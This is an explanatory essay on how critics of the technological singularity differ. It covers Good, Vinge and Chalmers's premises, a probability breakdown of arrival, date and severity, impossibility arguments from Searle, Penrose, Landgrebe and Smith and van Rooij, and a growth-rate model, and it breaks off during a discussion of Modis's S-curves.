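# Do Critics of the Singularity Dispute Its Arrival, or Only Its Timing and Severity?

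## What the singularity claim says, and three ways to dispute it

The technological singularity is a hypothesised turning point at which machine intelligence far exceeds human intelligence, progress accelerates, and human affairs can no longer go on as before. Writers on technology borrowed the word from mathematics and physics, where a singularity is a point at which a quantity becomes infinite or undefined. The idea took its modern form between the 1960s and the 1990s. Its critics disagree with one another. Some hold that machines will never match the human mind. Others think they will, but in one to three centuries. A third group expects very capable machines quite soon but doubts that the consequences will be dramatic. All of these people are called "sceptics", so the label alone gives a reader little idea of what a particular critic expects.

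### Good, Vinge and Kurzweil

The use of "singularity" for technology goes back to a conversation with the mathematician John von Neumann. In 1958, his colleague Stanislaw Ulam recalled talk of technology speeding up towards "some essential singularity in the history of the race". A few years later, the statistician I. J. Good proposed the mechanism that most writers since have relied on.

Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, imagined a machine that could "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Since designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design a better machine than people can, and that machine could design a better one still. Good called the result an "intelligence explosion". He thought it more probable than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine in the twentieth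 century. He wrote that it would be the last invention people need ever make, so long as it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control", and he opened the paper by declaring that human survival depends on building one early. Good was making separate claims about whether such a machine could set off an intelligence explosion, when it would be built, and what would follow, and one of these can be false without the others being false. The date he gave has passed, for example, but that has little bearing on whether a clever enough machine could design a cleverer one.

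Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, gave the event its name. In *The Coming Technological Singularity*, Vinge (1993) told a NASA symposium that people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence within thirty years, and that the human era would end shortly after. He said he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He based these dates largely on the steady improvement of computer hardware. He listed several routes: computers that "wake up", networks that do the same, people joined closely to their machines, and biological improvement of the brain.

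Vinge wrote of the singularity that "maybe it won't happen at all". If single neurons do far more computing than most researchers believed, he wrote, the computers of the day might be ten orders of magnitude (a factor of ten billion) short of a brain, and hardware progress might level off in the early 2000s without any machine ever waking up. He did argue that if the singularity can happen, it will, because each advance in automation brings such an economic and military advantage that a law against it only ensures that somebody else gets there first. He treated how bad the aftermath could be as a separate question. His answer was "Pretty bad", with human extinction among the possibilities and perhaps not the most frightening of them.

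The inventor Ray Kurzweil brought the idea to general readers in *The Singularity Is Near* (2005). *Making AI Inevitable* (Fisher and Severini, 2025) summarises his argument. Each technology grows fast and then levels off in an S-shaped curve, but a new one takes over and climbs more steeply, so technology as a whole keeps growing exponentially. Kurzweil calls this the Law of Accelerating Returns, which other forecasters dispute. He traces it back to the Big Bang and forward to 2045, his date for the singularity, which he pictures as a fusion of human and artificial intelligence.

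### Eden's three parts

These accounts differ in cause, date and mood, and may not describe the same event. Eden (2016), in *The Singularity Controversy*, recalls how this hampered criticism. Amnon Eden, of the Sapience Project, a London think tank, had studied the subject with colleagues since 2009. They found many valid objections but could not tell which claim the objectors were disputing. So they invited experts on both sides to write for one volume, and printed a short rebuttal from a known critic after each essay.

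Eden concluded that every careful account of a singularity by the middle of this century combines superintelligence, acceleration and discontinuity. Superintelligence means minds so far beyond ours that IQ scores would be meaningless for them. Acceleration means a rising rate of growth in some quantity, which differs by author. For Good it was intelligence, for Kurzweil the amount of computing a dollar buys, and for the economist Robin Hanson the economy. A critic who shows that chips are improving more slowly therefore answers Kurzweil's claim but barely affects Good's. Discontinuity means a break that prevents people living before it from foreseeing what comes after, much as nobody outside a black hole can see past its event horizon. In some accounts the break takes a few hours, and in others it takes decades.

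A critic can accept two of the parts and reject the third. Eden's example is the physicist Eric Chaisson, who measures galaxies, living things and aircraft by the rate at which energy flows through a given mass of them. Chaisson finds acceleration in this measure and expects minds beyond the human to come next. He rejects the discontinuity, since on a cosmic scale he sees no reason to call that step "any more important" than earlier rises in complexity. This objection is milder than it sounds, because Chaisson could accept Vinge's comparison of the singularity with the rise of human life on Earth and merely add that such things have happened before. The rise of humans still mattered to the other animals that lived through it, even if it was one such step among several.

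Chaisson's case also raises a problem of definition. He denies that the singularity will arrive if the term includes a break with the past, but if it means only the appearance of machines far beyond human intelligence, he accepts that it will arrive and disputes how much it will matter. The more useful definition counts the appearance of such machines as arrival and treats the size of the break as a question of severity. Otherwise, anyone who expects a mild outcome would by definition deny that the singularity will happen.

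Eden found another ambiguity. Some writers mean superintelligent machines, which they usually see as a danger, and others mean people who have enhanced themselves until they are superintelligent, which they usually see as a hope. Doubting that humans will merge with computers is an objection to Kurzweil but not to Good, whose machine doesn't depend on a merger.

### Chalmers's argument

In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) set out the case in numbered premises, so anyone who rejects the conclusion has to say which premise is wrong. He first narrowed the word "singularity", which people use loosely for any ever-faster technological change with unpredictable results. In its strictest sense, it means that speed and intelligence go to infinity in a finite time. Suppose that designers need two years to double the speed of computers, and that the designers are themselves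 programs running on those computers. The next doubling takes one year, the one after it six months, then three months, and so on, so all the doublings together never take more than four years. Physics rules out the infinity, as Chalmers grants, but leaves room for a very large increase. He settled on a middle sense, Good's explosion of intelligence, with or without an explosion of speed.

He then distinguished grades of machine. AI, in his usage, is at least as intelligent as an average human. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, stands as far above the cleverest human as that human stands above a mouse. He measured intelligence by behaviour alone, so that a machine can count as AI++ whether or not it is conscious. The premises, slightly reworded, are these:

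1. Equivalence: people will build AI, before long, absent defeaters.
2. Extension: once AI exists, AI+ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.
3. Amplification: once AI+ exists, AI++ will follow soon after, absent defeaters.

From these it follows that there will be AI++ "before too long", again absent defeaters.

Chalmers gave two arguments for equivalence. The first is that the brain is a machine, and people will eventually be able to simulate it closely enough to reproduce its behaviour. The second is that evolution produced human intelligence without foresight, so people, who have some, should be able to do the same much faster.

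The case for extension depends on builders reaching human-level AI by a method they can easily improve, which Chalmers calls an extendible method. Ordinary reproduction produces human-level intelligence but is not obviously extendible. Neither is copying a brain into a computer, because a more exact copy would not be more intelligent, though a copied brain might run faster or help researchers find another method. Programs and learning algorithms can nearly always be improved, so whoever reaches AI by those means should reach AI+ soon afterwards.

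Amplification is a more precise version of Good's step. Call the first AI+ system AI₁ and its maker AI₀, and let δ be the gap in intelligence between them. Suppose that each system can make a successor more intelligent than itself by at least δ. After n further steps the gain is at least n × δ, and on any sensible scale of intelligence enough steps will reach AI++. This depends on what Chalmers calls the proportionality thesis, that an increase in intelligence always brings a proportionate increase in the ability to design intelligent systems. If returns diminish along the way, the sequence can stall before it reaches AI++. Chalmers called the thesis the most crucial assumption in the argument, and he was mildly disappointed that none of the 26 commentaries on his paper concentrated on it.

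### The time limits and the defeaters

A hurried reader will skip "before long", "soon after" and "absent defeaters". Each of them is a separate place to disagree.

Chalmers stipulated that "before long" means within centuries and "soon after" means within decades. "Before too long" covers all the steps together, so it allows an extra century or so. He chose these periods to be conservative, because others had predicted much earlier dates. Good gave 2000, Vinge gave 2005 to 2030, and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky gave 2021 in a 1996 article, an estimate he later abandoned. Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030 and the singularity fifteen years later. In 2010, Chalmers said that human-level AI before about 2040 would surprise him, and that the odds of it before 2100 were somewhat better than even.

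A critic can reject all of the bolder dates without refuting the argument. The AI researcher Igor Aleksander objected that existing systems showed human-level AI to be far off. Chalmers, in *The Singularity: A Reply*, answered that this may count against forecasts of years, and perhaps decades, but does little against a forecast of centuries. His answer is logically sound, but a claim that allows for centuries is not much help to anyone planning for the next thirty years.

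People also interpreted the same wording in opposite ways. The Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET) carried a hostile account of Chalmers's lecture that gives his opening premise as "There will soon be AI". The philosopher Jesse Prinz (2013), by contrast, took the time frame to mean that AI++ will not arrive in the lifetime of anyone alive today, unless lifespans are greatly extended. Neither reading fits the published version, in which "within centuries" is an outer limit, compatible with both next year and 2250. By Chalmers's own odds, a child born in 2010 had a fair chance of seeing human-level AI, and he thought "within years" would not be an unreasonable guess for the steps after it.

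A critic can also dispute "soon after." She might expect human-level AI in 2035 but hold that AI++ will take another three hundred years. Chalmers's induction allows this because it doesn't specify how long each step takes. To get from "eventually" to "within decades," he needs an additional premise, that AI+ systems will run on hardware much faster than brains. A critic who denies only that premise still accepts that AI++ will arrive, but expects it later. Her objection also bears on severity, because a slower transition would give governments and firms time to adjust.

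In the phrase "absent defeaters", a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems, human or artificial, from using a capacity they already have to create further intelligent systems. (If it meant anything that prevents a singularity, the conclusion would be nearly empty.) Situational defeaters include war, disaster and resource shortages. Motivational defeaters, which Chalmers thought the most likely, are cases where the builders do not want to continue or somebody makes them stop. A person can therefore accept every premise and still expect no singularity. Prinz suggested that humanity may destroy itself first, through disease, environmental ruin or weapons, and Chalmers replied that he was happy enough with the limited conclusion.

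A forecaster must also consider events that could stop the attempt. Someone who is 90% sure of the premises and gives a one in three chance to a war or a ban that ends the attempt for good should put the probability of arrival at 60%. A war that only set technology back a hundred years would instead change her estimate of the date. A campaigner who expects a worldwide ban to hold and an engineer who thinks the machine impossible would both answer no to "will it ever happen?", although the campaigner may believe everything Good wrote.

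Chalmers's argument leaves open whether the outcome would be good or bad. He mentions a cure for all known diseases and an end to the human race as possible results but does not choose between them. He stops quoting Good's passage just before the proviso that the machine be docile. Someone who disputes only the harm can therefore accept his whole argument.

His plan to make opponents name a premise worked in part. By his count, about seven of the 26 commentaries were wholeheartedly sceptical. Three of those engaged with the argument in detail, and the other four stated their doubts without really addressing it.

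### Whether, when and how severe

Sorting critics by the premise they reject suits an argument about machine intelligence, but it leaves out much of what people dispute. Three questions cover more of the disagreement: whether the singularity will ever happen (arrival), when it will happen if it does (date), and how large, fast and harmful its effects would be (severity). An earlier paper, *The Singularity Overview and Framework* (Philosophical Disquisitions, 2012), separated an Explosion thesis, an Unfriendliness thesis and an Inevitability thesis. None of these is specifically about the date, and disagreements about the date are easy to mistake for disagreements about the other questions.

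The three answers combine in a short formula. Let T be some year, such as 2100, and let "severe" mean an outcome past some stated threshold, such as existential catastrophe (human extinction or a collapse of civilisation from which there is no recovery). Then:

P(severe outcome by T) = Σ P(arrival in year t) × P(severe, given arrival in year t), over all years t up to T

The calculation multiplies the chance that the event arrives in a given year by the chance that it turns out badly if it does, then adds the results for all years. For simplicity, it counts a disaster in the year the event arrives, although a slow disaster might take decades to unfold.

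Three people could all put the chance of catastrophe from this source by 2100 at 2%, for different reasons. Anna doubts that anyone can build such a machine. She puts the chance at 10%, and thinks that if it comes at all, it will come before 2100. Ben is nearly certain that somebody will build one eventually, but thinks it is a long way off. Clara expects one this century and expects it to go well.

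| | Arrival ever | Arrival by 2100 | Severe, given arrival | Catastrophe by 2100 | Catastrophe at any time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anna | 10% | 10% | 20% | 2% | 2% |
| Ben | 95% | 10% | 20% | 2% | 19% |
| Clara | 95% | 80% | 2.5% | 2% | about 2.4% |

A pollster who asks only about catastrophe by 2100 would get the same number from all three people. But Ben thinks a catastrophe is nearly ten times as likely overall as Anna does, and he places most of that probability after 2100.

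They would also respond differently to news. If each became certain that superintelligent machines will arrive before 2100, Anna and Ben would raise their estimates of the risk this century from 2% to 20%, while Clara would raise hers only to 2.5%. If instead a discovery persuaded all three that such machines, once built, would have a 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, Anna and Ben would raise their estimates to 5% and Clara would raise hers to 40%. A crux is a question whose answer would change a person's view on a larger dispute. For the risk this century, Clara's crux is severity, while Anna and Ben's is whether the machines arrive by 2100. Anna and Ben disagree about what happens after 2100.

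Date and severity are separate questions, but the answer to one can depend on the other, so the formula attaches a year to severity. For example, Ben may think that people with an extra century to prepare would handle the machines better, and that the chance of catastrophe falls to 5% for any arrival after 2100. His figure for all time would then drop from 19% to about 6%.

### Two meanings of "near-term" and "long-term"

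The labels "near-term" and "long-term" cause a lot of confusion because people use them for two unrelated contrasts. Sometimes the contrast is between forecasts, as when Ben says "not soon" and Anna says "not ever", or nearly that. At other times it is between concerns, as some people care most about harms AI does now, such as unfair decisions or intrusive surveillance, and others about the far future.

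A concern is a judgement about priorities, and a forecast can't be inferred from it. In 2010 Chalmers did not expect human-level AI for at least thirty years, but he still wanted people to think hard about the singularity. The AI researcher Drew McDermott doubted the singularity and also thought that environmental catastrophe and nuclear war deserved more attention, but he could have held either opinion without the other. Someone could consistently expect superintelligence by 2035 and work on present harms because those are the harms they know how to reduce. The dispute over priorities has its own arguments, but listeners confuse it with the dispute over forecasts when they take "this distracts us from present harms" to mean "this will never happen", or "this is two hundred years away" to mean "our descendants can look after themselves".

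### Fisher and Severini's strong and weak sceptics

Fisher and Severini, who work on politics at Georgetown University, have classified the sceptics differently. They ask whether AI will transform society and set aside whether the transformation would help or harm. They call people who expect it "transformationalists" and those who doubt it "skeptics". Each camp has strong and weak members, who differ in how much they think anyone can know about the distant future.

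Weak sceptics are willing to make long-run technology forecasts but dispute the rates or the models. The leading example is Theodore Modis, who argues that the growth Kurzweil takes for exponential will level off. Strong sceptics think that such forecasts are meaningless, or that they should give way to shorter-range ones. Fisher and Severini place the philosophers Margaret Boden and John Searle in this group, along with the economist Daron Acemoglu. Searle denies that intelligence can exist outside biology, and Acemoglu limited his estimate of AI's effects to ten years and expected them to be small.

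The strong sceptics differ in how their views bear on the singularity's arrival, date and severity. Searle's objection concerns arrival, so a follower of his would enter zero for every year in the formula. Acemoglu estimated small effects over a single decade, to about 2034, and declined to look further. He therefore gives no figure for later years, which is different from entering zero, and leaves the question of arrival unanswered.

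Weak sceptics also differ among themselves. A forecaster who believes that growth levels off might place the plateau below human intelligence, in which case the singularity never arrives, or well above it, in which case it arrives but growth later levels off. Kurzweil maintains that he and Modis disagree only about how long the levelling-off will take. A weak sceptic may therefore deny that the singularity will arrive, while a strong one merely refuses to discuss whether it will.

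Fisher and Severini's account of the other camp, strong transformationalism, needs a similar correction. They use Vinge as its model and treat him as believing the singularity is inevitable, but in 1993 he called it inevitable only if it is possible. Their underlying question, whether AI will transform society, also conflates arrival with the size of the effects. An economist who expects human-level machines by 2040 but thinks they will spread slowly through the economy could end up in the same camp as Searle, who expects no such machines.

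## Arguments that machines will never reach human-level intelligence

People who say that machines will never match the human mind may mean that no machine will ever do what an intelligent person can do, or that a machine could do all of it and still understand nothing. Yampolskiy (2021), in *AI Risk Skepticism*, lists "Superintelligence is Impossible" and "AI Can't be Conscious" as separate objections. Good and Chalmers described the singularity by what machines would do, so an argument about understanding can be sound without making the singularity any less likely.

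### Searle's Chinese room

The philosopher John Searle published the best-known argument about understanding in 1980. He imagined a man who knows no Chinese, alone in a room with a rule book in English. People outside pass in questions in Chinese. The man looks up the shapes in the book, copies out other shapes as it directs and passes them back. To the people outside, his answers look like those of a native speaker, but he doesn't understand a word. Searle held that a computer running a program is in the man's position:

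1. A program is a set of rules for handling symbols by their shape.
2. A mind has thoughts, and thoughts are about things.
3. Handling symbols by their shape is not enough to produce thoughts about things.
4. Therefore, running a program is not enough to produce a mind.

The room supports the third premise. Some critics reply that the man is only one part of a system, and that the system as a whole understands Chinese. Searle answered that the man could memorise the book and would still understand nothing. Philosophers have argued about this for over forty years, but the singularity can be judged without settling it, because Searle assumes that the room gives perfect answers. A machine could set off Good's intelligence explosion without understanding what it was doing.

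Fisher and Severini read Searle a little too strongly, since he thought of the brain as a machine and allowed that an artefact with the same causal powers could think. Someone who accepts his argument can put the probability of arrival at zero if arrival requires computers that understand, but can't use the argument to estimate that probability if arrival is defined by what computers can do.

In a 2014 review of Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence*, Searle wrote that computers rising up to kill us "is not a real danger", because they have "no motivation, no autonomy, and no agency" (quoted in Hibbard (2014), *Comment on John Searle's "What Your Computer Can't Know"*). He accepted that a computer can fly an aeroplane or win at chess without being conscious. But he thought that a malicious machine is a threat only if its malice is real, and that nothing unconscious can have real malice.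 This objection concerns severity, and it is weak, because a chess program has no real desire to win and still beats nearly everyone who plays it. A machine that pursued a harmful goal in the same way would do as much damage as one with real malice.

A better defence of Searle is that understanding is what lets people cope with new situations, so a machine without it will eventually reveal the lack, and the perfect answers in Searle's story will never occur. But this is a claim about behaviour, which Searle's premises don't support and tests can count against. In *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity* (2011), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson asked what resources a program would need to pass for human in conversation. A giant table with a suitable reply to every possible conversation up to a fixed length would pass any test of that length, so a program could pass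 in principle. But the table would be far too large to build. With 30 characters to choose from, there are more than 10^147 possible conversations of 100 characters, and the observable universe holds roughly 10^80 atoms. The sceptic therefore has to show that every program that passes, or every way of finding one, needs resources that grow unmanageably fast as conversations get longer. Aaronson thought this was far from obvious.

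Recent experiments bear on this reply, though not on Searle's own argument. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, had judges chat by text with a person and a program at once for five minutes, then identify the person. When the researchers told OpenAI's GPT-4.5 to play a human character, judges picked it as the person 73% of the time. Five minutes is short, but the judges should have done better if a lack of understanding always showed quickly in conversation.

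### Dreyfus on skill and Penrose on Gödel

The philosopher Hubert Dreyfus argued in *What Computers Can't Do* (1972) that computers would never match people outside narrow tasks with clear boundaries. He held that intelligent action depends on skill and on a sense of what matters in a situation, while computers have only facts and rules to work with. In his view, nobody can fully write down that sense as facts and rules, because every rule needs another rule to determine when it applies.

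The premise about computers was a fair description of AI in 1972, but it doesn't fit neural networks, which learn a task by adjusting their internal numbers on examples, without anyone writing rules for it. Dreyfus took up neural networks in the 1992 edition and argued that one would generalise as people do only if it shared their needs and had a body like theirs. Jones and Bergen's result counts against this for short conversations, since GPT-4.5 has no body and still followed the context well enough to fool judges. The result has little bearing on nursing or carpentry, where Dreyfus's argument was always more plausible.

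The mathematical physicist Roger Penrose argued in *The Emperor's New Mind* (1989) and *Shadows of the Mind* (1994) that mathematicians can do something no computer can. He relied on a theorem that Kurt Gödel published in 1931:

1. If mathematicians' ability to recognise truths were a computation, some consistent formal system F would generate exactly the truths they can recognise.
2. By Gödel's theorem, for any such F that includes arithmetic there is a true sentence G that F cannot prove.
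3. Mathematicians can see that G is true.
4. Therefore F does not capture their ability, and since F could be any system, their ability is not a computation.

Most critics attack the third premise. A mathematician can show that *if* F is consistent, then G is true, but F can prove this too. To conclude that G is true, she would have to know that F, an enormous description of her own reasoning, contains no contradiction, and mathematicians make mistakes. Alan Turing answered a similar objection in 1950. As quoted in *Beyond Turing Machines* (2009), he accepted "that there are limitations to the powers of any particular machine", but replied that nobody had proved that people are free of such limitations.

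Penrose's argument does concern behaviour, because it implies that some mathematical feats are beyond any computer. But it would not rule out human-level intelligence in every machine. Penrose suspected that the brain uses undiscovered physics that no computer can imitate, and engineers might one day build machines that use it too. *Turing Machines cannot simulate the human mind* (2022), a preprint that argues along similar lines, proposes quantum computers as the way forward, but these would not help, because Gödel's theorem applies to them equally. They can solve some problems faster than ordinary computers, but they compute no function that an ordinary computer could not eventually compute.

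In July 2025, experimental systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for school pupils, enough for a gold-medal score. Penrose could accept this and keep his conclusion, since a computer might solve every contest problem and still have a Gödel sentence it cannot prove. But the result shows that programs can find difficult proofs without the non-computable ingredient he attributes to human minds. Anyone who uses his argument against the singularity must explain why designing better computers should need that ingredient.

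### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

Landgrebe and Smith (2022), in *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World*, make the most sweeping recent claim of impossibility. Jobst Landgrebe founded an AI company and Barry Smith is a philosopher at the University at Buffalo. Their argument, which they kept in a second edition in 2025, runs roughly as follows:

1. Human intelligence is a capability of a complex system, the human brain and nervous system.
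2. To engineer a machine with such intelligence, someone would need a mathematical model that predicts how the system behaves.
3. Nobody can build an adequate model of this kind for a complex system.
4. Therefore AGI is impossible, and so is a singularity.

Landgrebe and Smith use "complex system" to mean one that evolves, takes in energy from outside, depends on context and has no fixed set of possible states. People can model such systems in part. In *Why machines do not understand* (2023), they compare a computer's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which captures some of the weather but not all of it.

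The formal core of the argument is that complex systems are "non-ergodic". In an ergodic process, the average along one path over a long time equals the average across all possible paths. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, borrow a gamble as an example of a non-ergodic process. Each round multiplies a player's money by 1.5 or 0.6, with equal probability. Averaged across many players, money grows by 5% a round, because (1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05. Over many rounds, though, a single player's money tends to shrink by about 5% a round, because √(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949. If everyone starts with $100, the typical player has about 50 cents after 100 rounds, while the average is about $13,000 because a few players win enormous sums.

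Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. A learning algorithm reduces its errors on a set of examples, and the theory guarantees similar results on new cases only if they come from the same distribution. They argue that human life keeps changing the distribution, so success on past data does not guarantee success on new data. That is true, but the lack of a guarantee does not make failure certain, and people who learn from experience have no guarantee either. Their own example also weakens their argument, because the gamble is non-ergodic and yet can be modeled completely in one line. They reply that the example is too simple to carry over to real complex systems, but this implies that non-ergodicity alone does not make a system impossible to model.

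William Rapaport, a computer scientist and philosopher at the same university, examined Landgrebe and Smith's book premise by premise in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?* (2023). He separates two senses of "cannot", one meaning that nobody has yet found a mathematical method for modelling complex systems and the other that no such method can exist. Landgrebe and Smith need the second, stronger claim, which they liken to the proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will halt. But Rapaport found no comparable proof in the book, only remarks about "known" types of model and "existing" forms of mathematics, and an appeal to two famous physicists against the prospect of a mathematical revolution.

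Rapaport also rejects the premise that engineers must model the whole system. He argues that an AGI has to perform within the range of human ability, by whatever means, and that people get by in a complex world with incomplete knowledge. Landgrebe and Smith have since replied that they never asked for perfection, and that nobody has any idea how to model even a parrot's intelligence at any level of exactness. This reply also fails to prove impossibility, because it describes what people know at present.

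Landgrebe and Smith's argument against brain simulation has a similar weakness. Some physicists hold that a universal computer could in principle simulate any finite physical system, including a brain. Landgrebe and Smith answer that nobody could obtain the equations and starting state for roughly 10^26 interacting particles, which is a strong practical objection. They add that even an exact simulation would only reproduce one path of a non-ergodic system and could not forecast an open environment. But a living brain has the same limits, and they call it intelligent because it responds well without preparation, which an exact simulation would do equally well.

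Most of Landgrebe and Smith's argument concerns behaviour, so it contradicts the claim that the singularity will arrive. They also hold that machines will never have a will or consciousness, but that part of their case, like Searle's, doesn't rule out capable behaviour. Their boldest claim about behaviour has become harder to defend. In *There is no Artificial General Intelligence* (2019), they wrote that machine learning "cannot be extended to cope with human dialogue" outside highly restricted contexts. Chatbots now talk with millions of people about almost anything, though a defender could say that chatbots don't yet cope as well as a person would over weeks or months.

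In 2026, Landgrebe and Smith turned to benchmarks, the standard tests developers use to compare models. The best systems scored near 80% on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether a model can fix real software faults. OpenAI stopped reporting SWE-bench Verified results in February 2026, after its staff audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found material flaws in 59.4% of them. They also found that leading models could reproduce some reference solutions from memory. On SWE-bench Pro, which drew on private code to prevent such memorization, leading models scored about 23% at its release in 2025.

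These findings weaken the case that high scores prove general ability, but some of the flaws raise scores and others lower them. Memorised answers inflate a score, while faulty tests that reject correct solutions reduce it. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the harder tasks in SWE-bench Pro also explain part of the gap, and that bad benchmarks cannot prove AGI impossible.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that on tests with constantly renewed material, machines will fail to cope with "token sequences that are absent from their training material". The Olympiad problems of 2025 were new when the models attempted them. Landgrebe and Smith could answer that contest mathematics is a narrow and regular field, but then they would need to name a field in which a machine's success would change their minds.

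### The intractability proof and its flaw

In *Reclaiming AI as a Theoretical Tool for Cognitive Science*, van Rooij, Guest and colleagues (2024) claim to prove mathematically that nobody can feasibly produce human-like intelligence by learning from data. They accept that human thought is a form of computation, and therefore that some algorithm behaves as people do, but they argue that finding one would take an astronomical amount of time and data.

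They imagine an engineer, Dr Ingenia, who works under ideal conditions, with error-free data and any learning method, present or future. The data are pairs (s, b), in which s is a situation and b is something a person might do in it. Ingenia draws these pairs from a distribution D and looks for an algorithm A, with a program no longer than some limit K, such that:

Pr[A(s) ∈ B_s] ≥ |B_s|/|B| + ε(n)

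Here B is the set of all possible behaviours, B_s is the set of human-like ones in situation s, and n is the length of the description of the situation. The fraction |B_s|/|B| is therefore the chance that a random behaviour would be human-like. The margin ε(n) can be tiny, provided that it shrinks no faster than 1/n^d for some fixed d. Ingenia succeeds if she occasionally finds an algorithm that imitates people better than random guessing by this margin.

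The proof works by contradiction, using a puzzle called Perfect-vs-Chance, in which a solver receives sample inputs, each with a one-bit answer. Either a short, fast program predicts the answers perfectly, or no short program does noticeably better than a coin toss, and the solver must say which. Shuichi Hirahara showed in 2022 that this is intractable, meaning that, on standard assumptions, no method can solve it in a time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. If Ingenia had a fast learning method, the solver could give it the puzzle's samples as if they were human data, run it several times and test the best resulting program on fresh samples. The solver would answer "perfect" if that program beat chance, and "chance" otherwise. This would solve an intractable puzzle quickly, so no such method exists.

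van Rooij and colleagues conclude that any AI built in the next few decades will be a "decoy", wrong in exponentially many situations. Their claim is about behaviour, and although they write of the short run, the same reasoning would apply in 2200.

Guerzhoy (2024), in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*, traced the flaw to the proof's use of the symbol D. D is the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's problem, but in the proof it can be any distribution that some efficient program could sample from. The proof therefore shows that no fast method learns every such distribution, which computer scientists already knew, but not that the human distribution is among the hard cases. Human behaviour has a great deal of structure that a learning method can exploit. For instance, a person choosing a chess move nearly always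 chooses a legal one.

Guerzhoy illustrated the error by replacing "human behaviour" in the proof with the labels in ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. The mathematics stays the same, so the proof would imply that learning to classify those photographs is intractable, yet programs have done it well since 2012. The proof would also rule out learning to tell bright images from dark ones.

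Defenders of the proof might try to rescue it by showing that human behaviour contains hard cases too. For example, a person with pen and paper can carry out an encryption procedure, and nobody could learn to predict the output without the secret key. Guerzhoy replies that they would still have to show that such cases matter. They would also have to define "human-like" mathematically and address the possibility that some learning method happens to suit human data. He doesn't claim to have proved that AGI is possible.

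Even a repaired proof would not rule out Good's intelligence explosion, because it would apply only to Ingenia's task of imitating people. Chess programs beat people while playing very differently from them, and a machine could start the explosion by designing better machines in a way no human engineer would recognise.

Experiments cannot refute a theorem, but they can show whether it applies to people. The authors hold that existing systems fail even Ingenia's low standard. Ordinary chatbots seem to contradict this, because they routinely give sensible replies to questions, which a random string of letters almost never does. The authors can reply that their result concerns growth, so success in simple situations does not contradict it. But they do not say at what level of complexity the failures should begin. They also write that anyone who finds an AI very human-like has not tested it critically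 enough, which would let them dismiss any success.

### Is "AGI" too vague to arrive?

The linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna reject the terms of the question. In *The AI Con* (2025), they argue that "AI" is a marketing label for a mixed set of technologies and that there is no agreed definition of the "intelligence" AGI is supposed to have. On this view, "AGI will arrive" is neither true nor false, because a prediction can be true or false only if its terms refer to something definite, and "AGI" does not. They also object to AGI as a goal on political grounds.

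The objection that "AGI" has no clear meaning also defeats the claim that AGI will never arrive. Landgrebe and Smith can call AGI impossible only if the term is well defined, and van Rooij and colleagues need a definition of "human-like" that, as Guerzhoy points out, they don't have. Someone who accepts the objection therefore can't assign any probability to AGI's arrival, not even zero.

No test score can refute the objection, because people who disagree about what the word means will disagree about what the score shows. In 2023, Blaise Agüera y Arcas and Peter Norvig wrote that the chatbots of the day were already AGI, while others called the same programs narrow AI.

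The objection is strongest against claims about a threshold. A vague word can still have clear cases, as a man with no hair is bald even though nobody can say how many hairs make a man bald. Good's machine, which surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity, would be a clear case on almost any definition of intelligence. A forecaster can also avoid the word "intelligence" and make a checkable prediction, such as that by 2040 a company will design and train a better AI system with no human researchers involved. Bender and Hanna could still deny that the system was intelligent, but the prediction would be true or false either way.

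## Arguments that progress will slow before it runs away

Someone can accept that machines will match people at every task and still doubt Good's intelligence explosion. An explosion requires each improvement to speed up the next until machines far surpass their designers. The critics in this section expect progress to slow before then. A short equation shows what they would have to establish.

### A model of runaway growth

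Let I be the intelligence of the best machines on some scale, and suppose that those machines do the work of improving machines. Then:

dI/dt = c × I^a

Here dI/dt is the rate at which I rises, c sets the overall pace, and a is the strength of the feedback. When I goes up by 1%, that rate goes up by about a%. If a is greater than 1, the yearly percentage gain keeps rising and I becomes infinite on a definite date. If a equals 1, the percentage gain stays the same, so growth is exponential. If a is less than 1, I still rises, but by a smaller percentage each year.

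Suppose that I starts at 1 and c is 0.1, with time in years. The solutions are 1/(1 − 0.02t)^5 for a = 1.2, e^(0.1t) for a = 1, and (1 + 0.02t)^5 for a = 0.8.

| Year | a = 1.2 | a = 1 | a = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| 10 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 2.5 |
| 20 | 12.9 | 7.4 | 5.4 |
| 40 | 3,125 | 55 | 19 |
| 50 | infinite | 148 | 32 |

After five years the highest figure is only about 5% above the lowest. A forecaster would have to measure machine intelligence to within a few per cent to tell the three cases apart, which nobody can do. Even in year 10, the data look almost the same whether growth runs away forty years later or never does.

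Small errors in *a* also change the date greatly. With these settings, *I* becomes infinite in year 10/(*a* − 1), which is year 50 if *a* is 1.2, year 100 if *a* is 1.1 and year 500 if *a* is 1.02.

No real quantity becomes infinite, so the equation must stop applying before its result does. The exponential growth that Kurzweil predicts would never become infinite.

Growth in the slow case has no ceiling either. With a = 0.8, machines pass a thousand times their starting level in about year 149, compared with year 69 for exponential growth and year 37 for the runaway. A critic who proves that a is less than 1 has therefore shown that extremely capable machines would arrive later and more gradually. To show that they will never arrive, she must show that I itself has a limit.

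### Exponentials and S-curves

Theodore Modis, the physicist and forecaster who has been Kurzweil's most persistent opponent, argues for such a limit. Modis (2012), in *Why the Singularity Cannot Happen*, holds that natural growth is proportional both to the growth so far and to the growth still to come:

dX/dt = αX(1 − X/M)

M is the ceiling and α sets the steepness. While X is small, the bracketed term is close to 1 and the curve looks exponential. As X approaches M, the term approaches zero and the curve flattens, giving it an S shape.

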